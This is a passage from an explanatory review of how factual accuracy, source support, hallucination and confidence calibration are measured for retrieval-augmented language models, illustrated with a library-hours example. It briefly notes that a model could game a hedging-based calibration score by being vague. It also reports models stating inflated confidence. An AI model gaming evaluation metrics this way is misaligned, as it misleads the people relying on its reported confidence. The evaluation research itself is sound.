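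Another approach is to require the right dates as well as the right answer. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) graded eight models with and without this requirement. Scores fell by an average of 21.7% when dates were required.

A reference can also record when each fact holds. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) stores every fact with a start and an end time, and treats it as valid at time t if start ≤ t < end. These times mark when the fact is true, not when somebody wrote it down. "The library closes at 6 pm on Fridays" would have an end date, so it could correctly answer a question about last year but be wrong for this week.

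Working out the end date automatically is difficult. By default, NuggetIndex treats a fact as valid indefinitely unless the text gives an end date. A newer, conflicting fact replaces the old one only if at least two independent sources back it. If the town published one new page with the 5 pm closing time and left the old page online, NuggetIndex would mark both times as "contested", even though the new page is right. Lowering the threshold to one source would fix this case but also let a single mistaken page overturn a correct fact. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement only within the collection, and that coordinated misinformation could meet their threshold.

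### Contested and unverifiable claims

Some claims have no settled answer to compare with, because experts disagree, the evidence is lost, or the wording is too vague. Many evaluations exclude these claims. Yona and colleagues, for example, limit their argument to questions with "clear ground truth".

Leaving out unverifiable claims makes a model look more accurate. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Fadeeva and colleagues labelled 89.4% of claims true, 5.0% false and 5.6% unverifiable. They dropped the unverifiable claims before testing their methods, and 94.7% of the remaining claims were true. Both 89.4% and 94.7% are correct, but readers need to know the unverifiable share to interpret either figure.

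When a matter is contested, an evaluator can check a narrower claim. For example, they may be able to verify that historians disagree about a date even when they can't verify any particular date. An answer that states one side's date as settled fact would then be wrong about the state of the evidence, even if that date later turns out to be right.

### True answers that are still faulty

Suppose the assistant's search finds only the opening hours of a library in the next town, which also closes at 5 pm on Fridays. The assistant mistakes it for the local library and answers "5 pm". The answer is true, but the passage doesn't support it. If the next town's library changes its hours, the same mistake will produce a false answer. An accuracy score counts this lucky answer the same as a supported one, so a developer who wants to predict future errors also has to check whether the retrieved passages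 support the answers.

True claims can also mislead by omission. Suppose someone asks whether they can return a book at 4 pm this Friday, and the assistant replies, "The library closes at 5 pm on Fridays." The library is closed this Friday for repairs, but the answer's factual precision is still 1 because its only claim is true.

Factual recall would detect the omission only if the list of reference facts includes the repairs. Even then, the closure might be one of twenty items, and missing it would lower unweighted recall by only 0.05. Weighting by importance helps if the judge recognizes that this fact changes the answer. A more direct test is to ask whether someone relying on the answer would do the wrong thing.

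### How hard is it to label claims as true or false?

Fadeeva and colleagues needed true and false labels to test FRANQ, their method for estimating whether a claim in a RAG answer is true. They collected long answers to 76 questions and split them into claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search first marked each claim as true, false or unverifiable. Student volunteers then rechecked every claim marked false or unverifiable, but not those marked true.

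They chose this division because of a check on a random sample. GPT-4o's "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time. The table shows how it labelled 100 claims by Llama 3B that people had also labelled:

| Human label | GPT-4o: true | GPT-4o: false | GPT-4o: unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (82 claims) | 71 | 3 | 8 |
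| False (10 claims) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Unverifiable (8 claims) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 78 claims, fewer than the 82 it would have matched by marking every claim "true". Accuracy is a poor measure of a labeller when most claims are true, because the main purpose of labelling is to find the few that are false.

The manual review raised agreement from 78% to 91%, mostly by correcting the labels of true claims that GPT-4o had rejected. Six of the ten false claims were still labeled true after the review, because GPT-4o had marked them true and nobody rechecked them.

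Ten claims is a small sample, and a similar check on another model, Falcon 3B, found no false claims among those marked true. But the full Llama 3B data also suggests that the labels miss some false claims, since the finished labels mark 5.8% of its claims as false, compared with 10% in the sample that people checked in full. Anyone using these labels to measure how well a method detects false claims should expect some of its apparent false alarms to be correct.

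People also disagree about what is true. Two annotators gave the same label to 87 of 100 Llama claims. Because most claims are true, they would have agreed on about 71 by chance, so the kappa is only 0.55. The reviewed labels agree with human judgments 91% of the time, but those judgments are themselves uncertain.

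## Does support from sources make an answer true?

Labelling claims as true or false is slow, so a developer may be tempted to check them only against the retrieved passages. That would be enough if support guaranteed truth. The reasoning behind this hope has three premises:

1. The passages are true and current.
2. The passages concern the thing that the question is about.
3. The passages entail the claim.

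If all three hold, and "entail" has its strict logical meaning, the claim must be true. But a support check tests only the third.

### How each premise can fail

Only the first premise is false for the library's old hours page. The page is about the right library and entails the 6 pm claim, but it is out of date.

The second premise fails if the search returns an accurate, current page from the next town's library, which closes at 8 pm on Fridays. If the page doesn't name the town, the assistant may answer "8 pm", and a judge comparing the answer with the page will find a match. Dates cause the same problem. One question in *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives both figures only for 2015.

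Writing out names and dates in full helps a support check catch these errors. For example, a page about the next town's library does not entail that this town's library closes at 8 pm.

An example about pregnancy scans in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) supports the third premise. The retrieved passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Every number in the answer is in the passage, but someone who followed it might book a scan a month too early.

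Even when all three premises hold, an answer that is entailed in the everyday sense can be false. Suppose a current page gives a library's hours as "9 am to 5 pm on weekdays". Most people would conclude that the library will be open at 4 pm this Friday. If it is closed that day for a public holiday, they will be wrong, although the page is accurate as a general description.

### Four combinations of support and truth

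If a premise fails, the claim is no longer guaranteed to be true, but it may still be true. The library claims in the table below come from the assistant's original answer, and the bicycle claims come from an example by Fadeeva and colleagues in which a retrieved passage describes how pedalling turns the rear wheel.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Pedalling a bicycle spins its wheels" | "The library closes at 6 pm on Fridays" |
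| **Unsupported** | "Late returns are free" | "A bicycle burns fuel to maintain speed" |

Support and truth agree about the bicycle and disagree about the library.

Claims that are true but unsupported can be common. In Fadeeva and colleagues' long answers from Llama 3B, 62.6% of claims were unsupported, but 91.0% were true. Even if every supported claim was true, more than half of all claims were both true and unsupported. Fadeeva and colleagues prompted the model to draw equal numbers of claims from the passages and from its own knowledge, which encouraged such claims, so an ordinary RAG system would probably produce fewer.

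### Estimating truth from support

Fadeeva and colleagues' method, FRANQ, estimates the chance that a claim is true by treating supported and unsupported claims separately:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true given supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true given unsupported)

This is the law of total probability, so it always holds. Suppose a claim has a 0.90 chance of being supported. If it is supported, it has a 0.95 chance of being true, and if not, a 0.40 chance. Then:

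P(true) = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895

If the document collection is badly out of date and supported claims are true only 60% of the time, the chance that the claim is true falls to 58%, although the chance that it is supported is still 90%. If only 30% of supported claims are true, compared with 40% of unsupported ones, support becomes a reason to doubt the claim.

The formula is exact, but FRANQ has to estimate each term:

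- **P(supported)** comes from AlignScore, a model that scores how well one text supports another, from 0 to 1.
- **P(true given supported)** starts from the probability that the language model assigned to the claim's tokens when it had the passages.
- **P(true given unsupported)** starts from the probability of the same tokens with the passages removed. An unsupported claim presumably came from training, so this probability should reflect how well the model had learned it.

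For short answers, FRANQ replaces the last two with measures of how much the model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

AlignScore can record partial support. For example, one retrieved passage describes a 10–30 day period in which most chestnuts ripen, and the model's answer calls this the best time to harvest them. The passage does not state that it is the best time, and AlignScore gives the claim a score of 0.61. More than 40% of claims score between 0.1 and 0.9.

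Multiplying many token probabilities together gives a tiny number, which needs converting into a chance that the claim is true. For a true claim about how long chestnuts take to ripen, the product was about 0.000003 with the passages and far smaller without them. FRANQ's main version uses labelled claims to fit one conversion curve for supported claims and another for unsupported ones. The supported curve gave the ripening claim a 0.6 chance of being true, and the unsupported curve gave it 0.13. Weighted by the claim's AlignScore of 0.98, the estimate was 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.13, or about 0.59.

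These steps don't check whether the passage is true. The 6 pm claim would get a high support score from the old hours page, and a model reading that page would assign "6 pm" a high probability. FRANQ would probably rate the claim as likely to be true, unless its labelled examples included many outdated pages.

### How well does FRANQ find false claims?

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ with two scores. With claims ranked from most to least suspect, the precision-recall score measures what share of the flagged claims are false, averaged over all cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 0.06 on their long answers, because about 6% of the verifiable claims are false. The rejection score measures how much accuracy improves when the system withholds its most suspect claims, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

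The table compares FRANQ's main version with the best of nine other methods in each case and gives the margins that Fadeeva and colleagues report.

| Model | Precision-recall: FRANQ | Best other method | Rejection: FRANQ | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 ± 0.012 | 0.124 ± 0.006 | 0.223 ± 0.025 | 0.207 ± 0.023 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.010 | 0.354 ± 0.017 | 0.258 ± 0.015 |
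| Llama 8B | 0.081 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.010 | 0.184 ± 0.027 | 0.138 ± 0.023 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.090 ± 0.008 | 0.112 ± 0.011 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | 0.216 ± 0.026 |

FRANQ has a higher precision-recall score than the best other method for two models, but the margins overlap. For the other two models, its score is lower and the margins do not overlap. Its only clear lead in the table is the rejection score for Falcon 3B.

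This comparison puts FRANQ at a disadvantage, because the best other method differs by model and a developer would not know in advance which to choose. Averaged over the four models, FRANQ's precision-recall score is 0.121, and no other method averages above 0.10. FRANQ's results also depend on which version is used. A version with conversion curves fitted to all claims together scored 0.150 on Gemma 4B, well above the main version, but only 0.043 on Llama 8B, which is worse than random.

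Even the better scores are low. A precision-recall score of 0.140 means that, on average, only about one flagged claim in seven is labelled false. FRANQ could help a fact-checker decide what to check first, but deleting every flagged claim would remove mostly true ones.

Scores on short answers were much higher, between 0.496 and 0.711, partly because far more of those answers were wrong. FRANQ's lead was often tiny. On Llama 3B, for example, FRANQ scored 0.631 ± 0.007, while a method that only compares the meanings of repeated answers scored 0.629 ± 0.008. On Gemma 12B, a trained classifier had a better rejection score than FRANQ (0.301 ± 0.008 against 0.283 ± 0.009).

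The same experiments show that a support score alone is a poor guide to truth. On Llama 3B's long answers, AlignScore separated supported claims from unsupported ones well (AUROC 0.856), but its precision-recall score for finding false claims was 0.075, barely better than random.

In another test, on short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore's rejection score fell to −0.028, so withholding the least supported answers was no better than withholding answers at random. FRANQ scored 0.478. In this test, the best way to judge supported claims was to measure their probability without the passages, which in effect checks the passages against what the model learned in training.

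On long answers, by contrast, FRANQ's estimate for supported claims added almost nothing. Replacing it with a constant lowered the rejection score only from 0.215 to 0.213. Most of FRANQ's benefit there came from sorting the unsupported claims, so these results give little evidence that it can catch supported errors like "6 pm".

### Is a true but unsupported claim a hallucination?

Niu and colleagues count information missing from the reference text as a hallucination, even if it might be true. In RAGTruth, their collection of nearly 18,000 RAG answers, annotators marked such details as a local officer's name and a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues reason that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their training data is out of date, and that models in RAG systems are usually instructed not to state facts without a source. They also gave possibly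 true statements an extra label so that other researchers could treat them differently.

Not everyone who uses the data makes that distinction. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if annotators marked any part of it for any reason. By that rule, hallucination rates on RAGTruth's questions range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Some automatic judges are equally strict. One in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) is instructed to fail any answer that adds information beyond the context.

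The strict rule makes most sense when someone has to audit the answer. A lawyer who finds an unsourced statement in a research memo can't rely on it until they have traced it to a case or statute. Tracing it takes time even if the statement is true, and saving that time was much of the reason for using a RAG system.

Fadeeva and colleagues call content a hallucination only if it is false. This definition suits open question answering, where someone asking how to harvest chestnuts mainly wants good advice. In the Llama 3B data, at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true, so a filter that removed every unsupported claim would remove mostly correct information.

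That percentage depends on the subject. Many web pages explain chestnuts and solar power, so a model can learn about them in training. A small town's library fees or a client's contract may not be in its training data, so its unsupported claims about those are much more likely to be wrong.

Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from falsehood by comparing output only with what the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the context, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers "Paris". The answer is factually correct, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

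This definition is most useful to people who train models, because the two problems need different remedies. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something can prevent hallucinations, but it doesn't teach the model new facts. A model with outdated knowledge needs new information, which retrieval can supply.

Evaluators usually can't search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. One of their tests asks short questions based on Wikipedia pages and counts every wrong or unverifiable answer as a hallucination. GPT-4o hallucinated on 45% of the questions it attempted. In practice, this test is very close to a truth test with Wikipedia as the reference.

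Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) also mix definitions in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They adopt Bang and colleagues' definitions but measure intrinsic hallucination with RAGTruth's labels, and they acknowledge that a true statement can then count as a hallucination.

The two library claims get different verdicts under the three definitions:

| Claim | Niu and colleagues | Fadeeva and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
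|---|---|---|---|
| "6 pm" (supported but false) | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "Late returns are free" (true but unsupported) | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Depends on whether the answer had to come from the page |

Evaluators can start labelling before they settle the argument. Fadeeva and colleagues use a labelling prompt to collect both a support label and a truth label, and evaluators with both can then calculate whichever rate a particular use requires.

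### Tests that reward false answers

Some benchmarks deliberately count a false answer as correct when the context supports it. About 1,000 of the 4,900 questions in FaithEval have a "counterfactual" context. To create these contexts, Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong answer to each. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The context describes wood as magnetic, and the benchmark marks "Wood is magnetic" as correct and "Wood is buoyant" as wrong.

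With no context, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly. With the false contexts, it scored 47.5%, where the score is the share of questions on which it gave the false answer. Ming and colleagues treat this low score as a lack of faithfulness, because the prompt tells the model to use only the context and people could find the expected answer in 95% of a sample of the contexts.

A model that always answered truthfully would score close to zero on FaithEval. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on it, and they scored 4–8% without any context and 53–63% with the false contexts. The paper's method, which has a model write down information from its training and compare it with the context before answering, raised the scores to 72–82%. With this method, the models followed the context much more often, and so made many more false statements about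 science.

Testing models this way makes sense because an assistant should follow a corrected hours page even if it learned the old time in training, and an evaluator can check this only with contexts that differ from what the model learned in training. FaithEval's other questions are less troubling because their contexts have missing or conflicting information, and the correct responses are "unknown" and "conflict".

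The counterfactual score is misleading when people treat it as a general measure of reliability. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and rewards strict adherence to the context even when the context is flawed. A model can therefore score higher on a safety test by answering that wood is magnetic when the context says so.

A better answer would be "According to this passage, wood is magnetic, but that is false." This reports the context accurately without misleading anyone. FaithEval prompts models for only the exact answer, which discourages a reply like this.

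Pushing models to follow the context can also make them take the wrong information from it. Zhang and colleagues examined errors on questions from SQuAD, a reading test, using contexts that conflicted with what the models had learned. With ordinary RAG, the model kept to its own knowledge in 16.4% of cases and took the wrong information from the context in 7.1%. A method that forced closer adherence to the context cut the first kind of error to 9% but raised the second to 16.4%, so the total rose slightly, from 23.5% to 25.4%.

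### Choosing between the context and training

Whether a model should follow a false context depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a document says needs the document's version, while someone who asks why branches float needs the real explanation. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) presents Intent-Guided Decoding, a method designed for both cases. The prompt sets either a strict mode, in which the model should answer from the context, or a truth mode, in which it should treat the context as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer.

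The method works in two stages:

1. It produces one short answer from the context and another from training alone. In truth mode, if the model finds the answer from training at least three times as likely when it works without the context, and the full prompt does not favor the context's answer, the method uses the answer from training.
2. Otherwise, it adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes. It compares the token's probability with and without the context, and shifts the output toward one source when the two differ. Strict mode starts with a strong preference for the context and truth mode with a moderate preference for training, but the model's confidence in each source can change the direction.

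Jin and colleagues tested five models in both modes on the same questions with false contexts. On the CounterFact set, Qwen3-32B with ordinary RAG gave the context's answer 99.0% of the time in strict mode. In truth mode, it gave the true answer only 10.0% of the time, despite a warning in the prompt that the context might be wrong. Intent-Guided Decoding raised this to 75.4%, not far below the 84.6% the model scored with no context. With Intent-Guided Decoding, the model still followed the context 99.6% of the time in strict mode.

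Some simpler methods did about as well as Intent-Guided Decoding on CounterFact but lost much more when the context was accurate. One of them, which chose between the two answers by comparing the model's confidence in each, scored 74.8% on CounterFact. On SQuAD questions with accurate contexts, it scored 41.8%, while Intent-Guided Decoding scored 89.8% and ordinary RAG scored 90.4%. Intent-Guided Decoding usually lost a few percentage points on accurate contexts, and 7.2 points at worst.

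These tests favor knowledge from training, because whenever that knowledge conflicts with the context, the context is wrong. In real use, the context is often newer than the training data. If the town publishes its new closing time and the model learned the old one, truth mode could change a correct "5 pm" back to "6 pm".

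## Calibration: does stated confidence match how often answers are correct?

The library assistant's two claims, each stated with 90% confidence, are too few to show whether it is well calibrated, because calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy over many answers.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration with an equation that must hold for every confidence level p from 0 to 1:

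P(answer is correct, given stated confidence p) = p

Evaluators can't test calibration exactly, because they have a limited number of answers and few of them may share the same confidence. Instead, they group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the fraction of its answers that are correct.

### Three scores for the same 100 answers

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the most common summary. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

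ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

The **Brier score** is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and no bins are needed. The score is "proper", meaning that a model gets its best expected result by stating its real estimate of the chance that it is right.

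**AUROC** measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

Suppose three systems give the same 100 answers, 60 of them correct, but state different confidence:

| System | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
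|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 on 50 answers (45 correct), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 1.0 where B states 0.9, and 0.8 where B states 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The AUROC for B comes from 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two tie in another 750. Counting each tie as half gives 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81.

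A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check. Someone who checked B's 50 low-confidence answers would find 35 of the 40 errors. With A, they would have to choose 50 at random and would find about 20. Calibration therefore does not imply discrimination, and the reverse doesn't hold either, since C ranks its answers exactly as B does but is far too confident.

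The Brier score combines the two properties, and a standard decomposition separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between confidence and the share correct. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** is the average squared difference between the share correct in each confidence group and the share correct overall. Higher is better.
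- **Uncertainty** is the overall share correct times the overall share wrong, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24, for B it is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24, and for C it is 0.13 − 0.09 + 0.24. If there are many distinct confidence values, an evaluator has to bin them first, and *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* warns that the resulting estimates of the components are biased.

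C is easy to repair. A developer with some labelled answers could learn that C's scores of 1.0 and 0.8 correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the corrected system would be B. Platt scaling, a common method of this kind, fits a smooth curve that maps scores to probabilities. As long as the curve rises, it can lower ECE but can't change AUROC. No such correction would help A, because its answers all have the same score.

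### How the choice of bins changes ECE

Bins that are too wide hide errors. Suppose a fourth system swaps B's confidence levels, stating 0.3 on the answers that are mostly right and 0.9 on those that are mostly wrong. With ten bins, its ECE is 0.6, which is very poor, but with a single bin, its ECE is 0 because its average confidence and share correct are both 0.6.

When confidence bins are too narrow, each contains few answers, so chance variation can look like miscalibration. Even if a system has exactly a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 answers, the share it gets right will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

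The number of bins can affect a comparison. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With 15 bins, stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.037 against 0.050. With ten bins, the two were almost equal, at 0.033 and 0.034. One safeguard is to compute ECE again with the same number of answers in every bin, as *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) does.

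Some evaluations instead report root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Scale AI publishes this measure for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. System C's RMS error would be 0.36, compared with an ECE of 0.30.

### What recent models' confidence is worth

A model like System C can still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, give a probability for each, and then attempt them. It resolved nine of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, or 10%, while its average forecast was 62%. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. Stating 10% for every conjecture would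 have given a Brier score of 0.093.

However, the AUROC was 0.714. The model succeeded on four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (24%) and on five of the rest (7%). A mathematician could use the forecasts to choose what to try first, although nine successes are few and some of the problems had related solutions. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates favors those it overrated, so it might be less overconfident on an ordinary set of problems.

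The same family of models can be much better or worse calibrated on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models three times on each of 41 questions about financial documents. When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the documents it needed, it stated 98.5% confidence on average and was right 83% of the time. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. That is weaker evidence of calibration than an ECE near zero, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Still, these results are a reason to distrust any claim that a model "is calibrated" if it doesn't specify the questions. Retrieved text can also shift a model's confidence.

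Brier scores don't measure calibration alone, though people often treat them as if they did. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them to rank 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most accurate. But both models' Brier scores round to 0.103, and Claude was underconfident on all four types of question.

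Five models had higher (worse) Brier scores than the baseline of 0.1875, which is the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. They weren't necessarily badly calibrated. System A is perfectly calibrated and right 60% of the time, but its Brier score of 0.24 is also worse than the baseline. The uncertainty term in the Brier score is largest when a model is right half the time, so a model that improves from 25% to 60% accuracy can get a worse score.

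### Which event is the confidence about?

A confidence value is hard to interpret unless we know what it is the probability of. Suppose a RAG system makes 100 claims and states 0.9 confidence for each. The context supports 90 of them, and 70 are true. If 0.9 is the probability that the context supports a claim, the system is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.09. If 0.9 is the probability that a claim is true, the confidence is 0.2 too high and the Brier score is 0.25.

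It also matters whether confidence applies to each claim or to the whole answer. The library assistant gave each of its two claims 90%, but if errors in the claims are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) also distinguishes confidence that a model states before solving a problem, which is about whether it will succeed, from confidence that it states afterwards, which is about a particular answer. A prompt that asks only "How confident are you?" doesn't specify whether to rate each claim or the whole answer, or whether to do so before or after solving the problem.

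A confidence score that detects one kind of error well may detect another poorly. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on three small, older models. On short questions with a reference answer, most of the methods separated correct answers from wrong ones at least moderately well. On RAGTruth, where they had to detect whether the context supported the whole response, the methods were much closer to chance. For Llama-2-13B, response length predicted unsupported content better (AUROC 0.75) than any of the 46 methods did (at best 0.69).

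The best methods on one dataset were rarely the best on another. For the same model, method rankings on different datasets had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 for different models on the same dataset. The datasets differ in length and task as well as in the event, so the event may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results show that a developer who wants to catch unsupported claims should not choose a method by how well it catches wrong answers.

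Even when it is clear which event the confidence refers to, faulty marking can make a model look overconfident. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When the models also had to search through irrelevant documents, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Provisional re-marking reduced that to about 50%.

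### Four sources of confidence

| Source | How it becomes a number from 0 to 1 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average over the answer's tokens | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Share of repeated answers with the same meaning | Several runs and a way to compare meanings |
| A stated number | Read directly from the output | One more request to the model |
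| Hedging words | Probability that readers take the wording to convey | Readers, or a judge standing in for them |

Evaluators can compute ECE and the Brier score for any of these once they have a number meant as a probability. AUROC also works for scores on any other scale.

**Token probabilities.** Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalizes long answers, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a length-normalized version, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and exponentiates the result. If a model gives the two tokens of "5 pm" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the normalized value is 0.6. Both values measure how likely the model is to use that wording, so a model that divides its probability between "5 pm" and "17:00" will look unsure of the time even though the two answers agree.

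**Agreement among samples.** Comparing meanings avoids that problem. If a model answers the question ten times and seven of the answers mean 5 pm, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues compared this measure with other sources of confidence on 842 questions, using Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly.

| Source | ECE (ten bins) | Resolution | Brier |
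|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues explain that its values cluster near the overall share of correct answers, much as System A's do. Agreement has twice the ECE and twice the resolution of stated confidence, and a developer could reduce agreement's ECE by recalibrating it.

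A stated number is the easiest confidence estimate to obtain, but it can depend heavily on how the evaluator asks. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. The number and the label had a rank correlation of only 0.13. The number was 90 or more in 87% of cases, and in about a quarter of those the model then chose to pass. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds, and a model with a 90% chance should have answered.

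Training can make a model's stated confidence far more informative. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. If the model's real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. For example, when q is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives 0.20.

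This training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating a confidence of 0.358 for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model's confidence must have been higher, on average, for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

People interpret hedging words like "probably" differently, so Yeh and colleagues represent a hedged statement as a spread of perceived probabilities, with an average and a measure of how closely readers agree. The average can be used to calculate ECE. They also score individual answers by how surprising the outcome would be to someone who trusted the wording, multiplied by the strength of agreement. A wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty when its wording is ambiguous, and a model could improve its score by being vague. Their experiments use language models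 in place of human readers, so the results also need checking with people.

### What happens to abstentions

An abstention has no answer to mark as correct or wrong, and leaving it out changes the scores. Suppose System B abstains on the 50 questions where its confidence is 0.3. ECE over the remaining 50 answers is still 0, and the Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.09. AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.5 because every remaining answer has the same confidence. By AUROC, the system now appears to have no discrimination, even though it used its confidence well in choosing when to abstain.

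ffrench-Constant and colleagues object to leaving refusals out because it flatters models that refuse difficult questions. They replace each refusal with a random choice at 25% confidence. This makes sense with four options, but a question like "When does the library close?" has no comparable level of chance. Agnimo and colleagues drop abstentions from their short-answer test.

For open questions, an evaluator can ask the system for a best guess and a confidence value before it decides whether to abstain. All three scores then cover every question. If that isn't possible, the evaluator needs to report the answer rate beside them.

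### The cost of removing errors

A system that abstains whenever its confidence is low loses some correct answers along with the wrong ones. How many correct answers it loses depends on discrimination, and Yona and colleagues argue that discrimination is too weak for models to eliminate errors this way. In the studies they review, AUROC for factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Many of these studies used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may do better.

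To estimate how many correct answers are lost when errors are filtered out by confidence, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71, and reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

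Both error rates are shares of all questions, including those the system declines. Of every 100 questions, the simulated system answers 36 correctly and 5 wrongly and abstains on 59, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. With the same distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers, though that figure depends heavily on how the simulation treats the very highest scores.

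AUROC alone doesn't determine how many correct answers a system loses when it abstains to avoid errors. System B has an AUROC of 0.81. By abstaining on the half of the questions where its confidence is lowest, it can cut its errors from 40 to 5 per 100 questions while losing only 15 of its 60 correct answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the share of questions answered correctly against the share answered wrongly at every possible confidence cut-off, instead of relying on ECE or AUROC.

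### Matching the wording to internal uncertainty

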